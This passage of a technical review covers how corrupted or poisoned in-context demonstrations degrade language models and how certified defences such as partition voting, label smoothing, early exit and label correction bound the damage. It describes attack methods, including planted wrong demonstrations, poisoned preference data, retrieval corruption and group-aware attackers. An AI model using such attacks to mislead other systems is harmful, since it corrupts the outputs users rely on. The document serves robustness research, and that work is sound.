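Li, Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to distance. Marked demonstrations near the query push the clean ones farther away, where the gate gives them exponentially less weight. But their corollary ranks only the clean demonstrations, so a marked demonstration that the gate fully suppresses should not push the clean ones away.

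Incomplete suppression is a more likely cause. Its effect can be negligible in one order of demonstrations and serious in another. Suppose σ is 0.5 for each of ten clean demonstrations and 0.05 for each of ten marked ones. If the marked ones are farthest from the query, they have about 0.04% of the total weight. If they are closest, they have 40%, and they would still have almost 10% if their σ were 0.01. This calculation describes a single layer, so it is only a rough guide to the three-layer model.

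Training can largely fix the weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model with the marked demonstrations at random positions for the first half of training and only next to the query for the second half. Its accuracy was 98.0% with the marked demonstrations farthest from the query, 98.3% with them at random positions and 95.5% with them closest.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) is more pessimistic about state space models, the family that includes Mamba. It argues that they favour recent input whatever their weights, and reports that targeted attacks on image classifiers succeed far more often when they alter the last tokens of the sequence than when they alter the first. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a gate that favours recent columns can still learn to discard one that has a familiar mark.

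In the SST-2 test, linear attention stays at about 70% accuracy although α exceeds one half, probably because some of the marked reviews have correct labels. If the six marked reviews are labeled by coin toss, correct labels have a majority in 66% of prompts and tie in another 23%, so a vote that breaks ties at random would be right 77% of the time.

A figure near 70% also fits the gradual decline of three-layer linear attention on synthetic data. In those tests, moving the marked demonstrations changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points at any α.

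### Order effects in language models

Researchers noticed that the order of demonstrations affects a language model's predictions well before they had theorems about it. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 tends to repeat labels that appear near the end of the prompt, which is called recency bias. Around the same time, Yao Lu and colleagues found that the best order of a given set of demonstrations could outperform other orders by up to 30%.

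Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared causal models with prefix models, in which the demonstrations can all attend to one another. They gave each model ten demonstrations in 20 different orders. Among the questions a model answered correctly in a majority of orders, they measured the share it got wrong in at least one. On SST-5, a sentiment dataset with five classes, the share was 58.4% for a causal Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 6.7% for the prefix model Flan-T5-XXL.

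This fits the theory of Ding and colleagues, but the models also differ in their training, so the mask may not explain the whole gap. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the difference was smaller, at 18–25% for the causal models and 10–11% for the prefix models.

Newer models are still sensitive to the order of demonstrations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 1.97 percentage points when the order changed and 2.25 points when the demonstrations changed. For GPT-5 nano, changing the order affected accuracy more than changing the demonstrations.

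Adding demonstrations doesn't always make accuracy less sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured the spread of accuracy over five random orders. As the number of demonstrations grew, the spread shrank on non-reasoning tasks but widened on reasoning tasks.

### One wrong demonstration at each position

These studies shuffled correct demonstrations. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) instead corrupted one demonstration at a time and varied its position in the prompt. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion.

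The experiments use two tasks that a model cannot solve from prior knowledge. In operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The model must infer the operation from a demonstration such as "5 ? 4 = 9", which shows addition, and apply it to new numbers. In fake word inference, invented words stand for colours and objects, and the model must work out which colour a word means.

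Without demonstrations, the models scored 32–42% on operator induction and 3–8% on the invented words. Guessing the operator gives about a third on operator induction. With eight correct demonstrations, the models scored 75–100%. To corrupt a demonstration, Jiao and colleagues computed its answer with a different operator or replaced the colour with another. The models could reason step by step before answering.

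A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 points in operator induction. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also contained seven correct demonstrations. The size of the drop varied with the position of the corrupted demonstration, although every demonstration was equally informative.

The local corrupted fraction cannot explain this. All eight demonstrations follow the same rule, so they all match the query, and the local fraction is only 12.5%. At that fraction, a vote that weighted every demonstration equally would never fail. The prior is also an unlikely explanation, since the models perform so poorly without demonstrations.

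Uneven weights that depend only on position are not a convincing explanation either. At most one position in a prompt can hold more than half the weight, so one wrong demonstration could reverse the vote in at most one position. Averaged over all positions, the loss could be at most 25 points with four demonstrations and 12.5 with eight. The overall average loss of 16 points is so close to these limits that a single demonstration would have to hold more than half the weight in nearly every prompt. More plausibly, a demonstration that contradicts the others changes how the model weights them all, much as a mislabelled copy changed the weights in TabPFN.

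When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in operator induction, the wrong answer matched the planted operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. There are only two wrong operators, so a random choice between them would match the planted one about half the time. The excess over 50% is therefore a better measure than the raw percentage of how strongly the corrupted demonstration misled the models.

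### Two kinds of attention heads

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read internal activations, to detect each operator. With one corrupted demonstration in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the planted operator in early and middle layers. The logit lens showed that the models' predictions settled on one answer only in late layers. In one example with three correct demonstrations and one wrong one, the correct operator had a probability of 0.39 near the final layer and the planted one had 0.22. The planted operator had 36% of their combined probability, although it appeared in only a quarter of the demonstrations.

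Based on this sequence, the researchers searched for two kinds of attention heads:

- Vulnerability heads attend heavily to a particular place in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the demonstration there is corrupt. They are most common in early and middle layers.
- Susceptible heads shift their support from the correct answer towards the planted one when a single demonstration is wrong. They are most common in late layers, like the label-copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found.

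To test whether these heads cause errors, Jiao and colleagues switched off five, eight or ten of them. The table gives the best relative change in accuracy for each kind of head on corrupted operator-induction prompts, and the range for randomly chosen heads:

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% | −0.9% to −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% | −0.4% to −4.2% |
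| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −0.7% to −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −0.9% to −4.9% |

The gains are relative, and they exceed 10% in only two of the four models. An 11% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. The results also depend on how many heads are switched off. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off five vulnerability heads had no effect, while switching off eight gave the largest gain in the study. But switching off random heads always lowered accuracy, so the selected heads do contribute to the errors.

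Vulnerability heads also explain part of the position effect. Switching them off reduced the variance of the loss across positions by 12–22%. It also made the most susceptible late heads in Qwen3-4B less responsive to the planted rule, which is evidence that the early heads feed the late ones.

Susceptible heads seem to be more general across tasks than vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads and four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Switching off susceptible heads identified on the invented words improved operator induction by 3.8% on average across the models.

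### Bounds for dependent demonstrations

Most error bounds assume that demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution. A bound without this assumption might be expected to cover order. Shen, Wang and Xiang (2026), in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios*, proved one for N demonstrations that may depend on one another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on the query is at most

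average loss over the sequence + β + discrepancy + 2L·√(2 log(2/δ)/N),

where L is the largest possible loss. The discrepancy measures how far the demonstrations differ in distribution from the query, and β limits how much the loss can change when someone replaces a single item in the context. Their version for several layers adds a term for approximating softmax.

The order of the demonstrations can affect the average loss and the discrepancy, because both depend on what came earlier in the sequence. But the average gives every position the same weight, 1/N, and β is a single limit for all positions. No term grows when a corrupted demonstration moves to a more influential position.

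The assumptions also remove the main sources of position effects. Shen and colleagues assume that the attention scores are bounded and that their sum grows in proportion to N, so each item's share of the attention shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Under a gate that always gives half the weight to the nearest match, that match's share would not shrink. In their multi-layer model, all demonstrations in a layer share one update based on the whole context, whereas a causal mask would give each position its own update. The bound therefore allows the demonstrations to depend on one another, but it does not limit the damage from a corrupted demonstration in the worst position.

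## Guarantees that do not depend on the model's inner workings

The theorems so far describe small models whose attention follows a known formula. No such theorem covers a large language model, but a user can still get a bound by changing how they query it. They can divide the demonstrations among several prompts and count the answers, or repeat one prompt with random changes to its labels. Both methods treat the model as a black box, so they work even if its attention puts nearly all the weight on one demonstration.

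### One vote per group

One method divides the demonstrations into non-overlapping groups, queries the model once with each group, and returns the most common answer. Each corrupted demonstration appears in only one prompt, so r corrupted demonstrations can change at most r answers. Each changed answer can move one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The result therefore stands if the lead exceeds 2r.

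Suppose nine groups vote 7 to 2, a lead of five. Two corrupted demonstrations can at worst make the vote 5 to 4, which leaves the answer unchanged. Three can make it 4 to 5, which changes the answer, so the guarantee covers r = 2 but not r = 3.

The argument also applies to the votes the user sees, which may already be corrupted. If the observed lead exceeds 2r, undoing up to r corruptions could not change the winner, so clean demonstrations would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, so *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), which studies classifiers adapted from a few possibly poisoned examples, measures certified accuracy, the share of queries that a method both answers correctly and certifies.

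The guarantee requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It also requires that corrupting a demonstration leave the other groups unchanged. If the groups are consecutive blocks of a list, inserting one demonstration shifts all the later ones and can alter many groups. Assigning each demonstration to a group based only on its content prevents this, but rewriting a demonstration can then move it to another group and change two votes.

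### The price of small groups

With m demonstrations per group, even a unanimous vote certifies the prediction only if the corrupted fraction α is below 1/(2m). This limit is 50% for groups of one, 12.5% for groups of four and 5% for groups of ten. If the nine groups above have four demonstrations each, the 7 to 2 vote certifies the prediction against up to two corrupted demonstrations out of 36, or 5.6%.

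Smaller groups raise this limit but give the model fewer demonstrations to learn from at a time. If only four of the 36 demonstrations share the query's pattern, at least five of the nine groups contain none of them. The model's answers for those groups depend on its prior or on less relevant demonstrations, and the lead may be too small to certify anything.

The method comes from work on poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into groups, trained a separate classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%:

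| Dataset | Groups | Examples per group | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 insertions or deletions |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 insertions or deletions |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 insertions or deletions |
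| CIFAR-10, trusted inputs | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 label flips |

On MNIST, using more groups improved the certificate even though the individual classifiers became much worse. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of the extra votes. In the last row, the attacker can change only labels, so every classifier can use features learned from all the images without their labels. A pretrained language model has similarly learned a lot about text before it is given any demonstrations, so using small groups in a prompt should reduce accuracy less.

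*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by reusing each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both versions come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if its conjecture holds and they use the most data-efficient learner.

### Partition voting in prompts

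The closest published use in in-context classification has a different purpose. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, divided demonstrations into disjoint groups so that an answer would reveal little about any one of them. They then added random noise to the vote counts. Their results without this noise show how well small groups work. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-3 Babbage, a small version of GPT-3:

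| Dataset | No demonstrations | One prompt with four | Vote of ten such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| AG News | 52.6 | 68.8 | 82.2 |
| TREC | 23.0 | 27.0 | 26.3 |

The vote matched or beat a single prompt on every dataset except TREC, where the difference was well within the variation between runs. But it used ten times as many demonstrations, so a comparison with one prompt containing all 40 would show more clearly how much accuracy is lost by splitting them. A unanimous vote of ten groups of four would certify the prediction against up to four corrupted demonstrations out of 40.

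*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies the idea to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The method splits the passages into separate groups, queries the model with each group and combines the answers. Combining free-text answers is harder than combining class labels, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha".

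*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studied corrupted examples directly, but for program synthesis, where a synthesizer must find a program that connects a few input-output pairs, such as full names and first names. The paper's defence synthesizes a program from each group of examples and takes a vote over the programs' outputs. On Playgol, a public set of such tasks, the defence kept an average accuracy of 92% under attack. On tasks from SyGuS, another public benchmark, the winning output typically led by about one vote, and an attacker who knew the groups reduced accuracy to zero.

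They also prove a limit for any deterministic method, using an argument like the one behind the one-half limit for unmarked labels. If the clean examples of two tasks differ in at most 2r labels, an attacker can make the two sets identical by changing up to r labels in each, so no deterministic method can be right for both. With three or five examples, two plausible tasks may differ in one or two labels, and r = 1 is then enough.

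Partition certificates can also greatly understate robustness to practical attacks. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that corrupted 10% of the preference data used to train a 1-billion-parameter language model. For one target topic, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. Corruption this widespread would normally reach all 20 parts, so no partition certificate could guarantee robustness to it.

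### Randomized smoothing over labels

Randomized smoothing keeps all the examples together but flips each label at random with a probability q that is below one half. It repeats this many times and returns the model's most frequent answer. An attacker's few flips then have a limited effect, because the random flips could have produced the same labels.

Changing one original label multiplies the probability of any particular set of noisy labels by at most (1 − q)/q. After r adversarial flips, the probability of the wrong answer has therefore grown by at most this factor to the power r. If p is the probability of the winning answer in a two-class task, that answer is safe as long as

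(1 − p)·((1 − q)/q)^r < 1/2.

With q = 0.2, each adversarial flip can multiply the wrong answer's probability by up to four. If this probability starts at 0.5%, it is at most 32% after three flips. A fourth flip would raise the upper bound above one half, so the certificate covers only r = 3.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced such certificates for training labels. They derive a different sufficient condition,

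r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))).

At q = 0.4 and p = 0.9, this certifies six flips, while the simpler condition certifies three. At q = 0.2 and p = 0.995, it certifies only two. An exact calculation takes longer but certifies about twice as many flips as the formula.

They used linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could bound p by calculation instead of sampling. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, at most 23 flips were enough to change an undefended classifier's prediction for over 99% of test images. Their smoothed classifier, with q = 0.0001, was guaranteed to classify 81.3% of the test images correctly despite up to 23 flips.

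### What smoothing a prompt would require

To smooth a prompt, a user would flip the demonstrations' labels at random, query the model and repeat. A linear transformer's score is also a weighted sum of labels, so the calculation for linear classifiers would also apply. For a language model, p has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy prompts all give the same answer, the probability of any other answer is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. At q = 0.2, this certifies the answer against three label flips.

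Very small values of q also can't be used when the probability is estimated by sampling. Certifying 23 flips at q = 0.0001 requires a wrong-answer probability below 10⁻⁹². Researchers can calculate a probability that small for a linear model, but no feasible number of queries could establish it.

The language model must also give a stable answer despite the added noise. In *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) flipped demonstration labels at random to keep the true labels private, using GPT-3.5 Turbo with 32 demonstrations on four two-class datasets. In a comparison with other private methods, accuracy was 94.11% with about 5% of the labels flipped and 94.12% with none flipped. But with only 5% flipped, 1,000 unanimous answers would certify only one adversarial flip. More noise gives a stronger certificate for the same p but lowers accuracy,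 and with half the labels flipped the model did about as well as with no demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues used each noisy prompt for a single answer, so they did not measure the accuracy of a vote over many noisy prompts.

Even with unlimited queries, the certified number of label flips can be far below the number actually tolerated. An equal-weight vote of 32 correct labels stays correct after any 15 flips, but the simple condition with q = 0.2 certifies only five. Label smoothing also gives no protection when an attacker rewrites the inputs. Partition voting covers rewritten inputs and needs far fewer queries.

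### Risk control by early exit

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average error instead of certifying each answer. It builds on Halawi and colleagues' finding that wrong labels harm predictions mostly in late layers.

At each layer in the second half of the model, the system reads off a prediction and its confidence, which is the probability of the most likely label. It stops at the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches λ, the system uses the zero-shot answer, which the model gives without demonstrations.

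The method controls the expected excess loss, which is the system's loss minus the zero-shot model's. If the zero-shot model is wrong on 20% of queries and the permitted excess is 5 percentage points, the guarantee allows an error rate of up to 25%. The guarantee is therefore less useful when the zero-shot model is less accurate.

Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold λ using a calibration set of queries with known answers. A statistical procedure called Learn Then Test selects a value that, with high probability, keeps the excess loss on new data within the limit. This procedure requires a loss between 0 and 1, but the excess loss runs from −1 to 1. Earlier work set negative values to zero, which ignores the benefit of good demonstrations. Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss instead.

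The experiments covered four Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and eight classification tasks. Half of each dataset was used for calibration and half for testing. In the main experiments, half of the prompts had correct demonstrations and half had permuted labels. The average excess loss stayed within the chosen limit for every model and task. At a limit of 5 percentage points, the models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with the earlier treatment of negative losses.

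### When the corruption differs from calibration

The guarantee assumes that calibration and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Wynn and colleagues varied the share of corrupted prompts from 5% to 90% and the limit still held, but they changed the calibration and test data together.

The bound can fail if only the test data change. Suppose the system's error is 15 points above the zero-shot error with wrong labels and 10 points below it with correct ones. With an even mix of the two, the average error is 2.5 points above the zero-shot error, which is within a limit of 5. If 90% of the prompts in use have wrong labels, the excess rises to 12.5 points. The guarantee also doesn't cover the corrupted prompts separately, and in some of the experiments their excess loss was above the limit.

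A kind of corruption absent from calibration could push the excess loss above the permitted level. If a tenth of the prompts contain such an attack, and the system gets all of them wrong when the zero-shot model would have gotten them all right, a permitted excess of 5 points can become 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 points. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strong guarantee for worst-case prompts, and they leave prompts that mix helpful and harmful context to future work. Most of the corrupted fractions α in this subject produce such mixed prompts. A threshold that no layer can reach would keep the excess loss at zero under any attack, but the model would then never use its demonstrations.

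### Correcting the labels

Some methods try to repair or replace corrupted demonstrations before the model sees them. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to read ten demonstrations and output a corrected list of labels. They trained it on a clean subset, a tenth of each training set, with artificial errors added. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query:

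| Dataset | No wrong labels, uncorrected | No wrong labels, corrected | Half wrong, uncorrected | Half wrong, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 70.3% | 71.1% | 52.5% | 67.4% |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 35.6% | 36.6% | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 65.7% | 64.2% | 50.3% | 64.0% |

On SST-5, with 10% of the labels wrong, only 67% of the corrector's output labels were correct, so it left more wrong labels than it received. GPT-Neo's accuracy still rose from 33.6% to 36.8%, perhaps because the corrector's errors were milder than random ones (for example, "good" in place of "great").

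*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) replaces suspicious demonstrations instead of correcting them. On one question-answering dataset, with demonstrations chosen by similarity and 60% of them corrupted by irrelevant answers, replacement raised the score from 5.9 to 9.6. With clean demonstrations, it lowered the score from 20.3 to 19.2.

These are average gains under random noise, with no worst-case bound. An attacker could look for wrong labels that the corrector leaves unchanged, or correct ones that it changes.

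Correction can be combined with partition voting without losing the certificate if the corrector handles each group separately. A corrupted demonstration can then still affect only one vote. If the corrector reads all the demonstrations before the split, one of them could change the labels in every group. Separate correction has a cost, because the corrector uses the other demonstrations as evidence. On MRPC with half the labels wrong, GPT-Neo's accuracy was 76.2% with a corrector that read ten demonstrations at once and 72.1% with one that read two at a time. (Kang and colleagues used a different method of choosing demonstrations in this test.)
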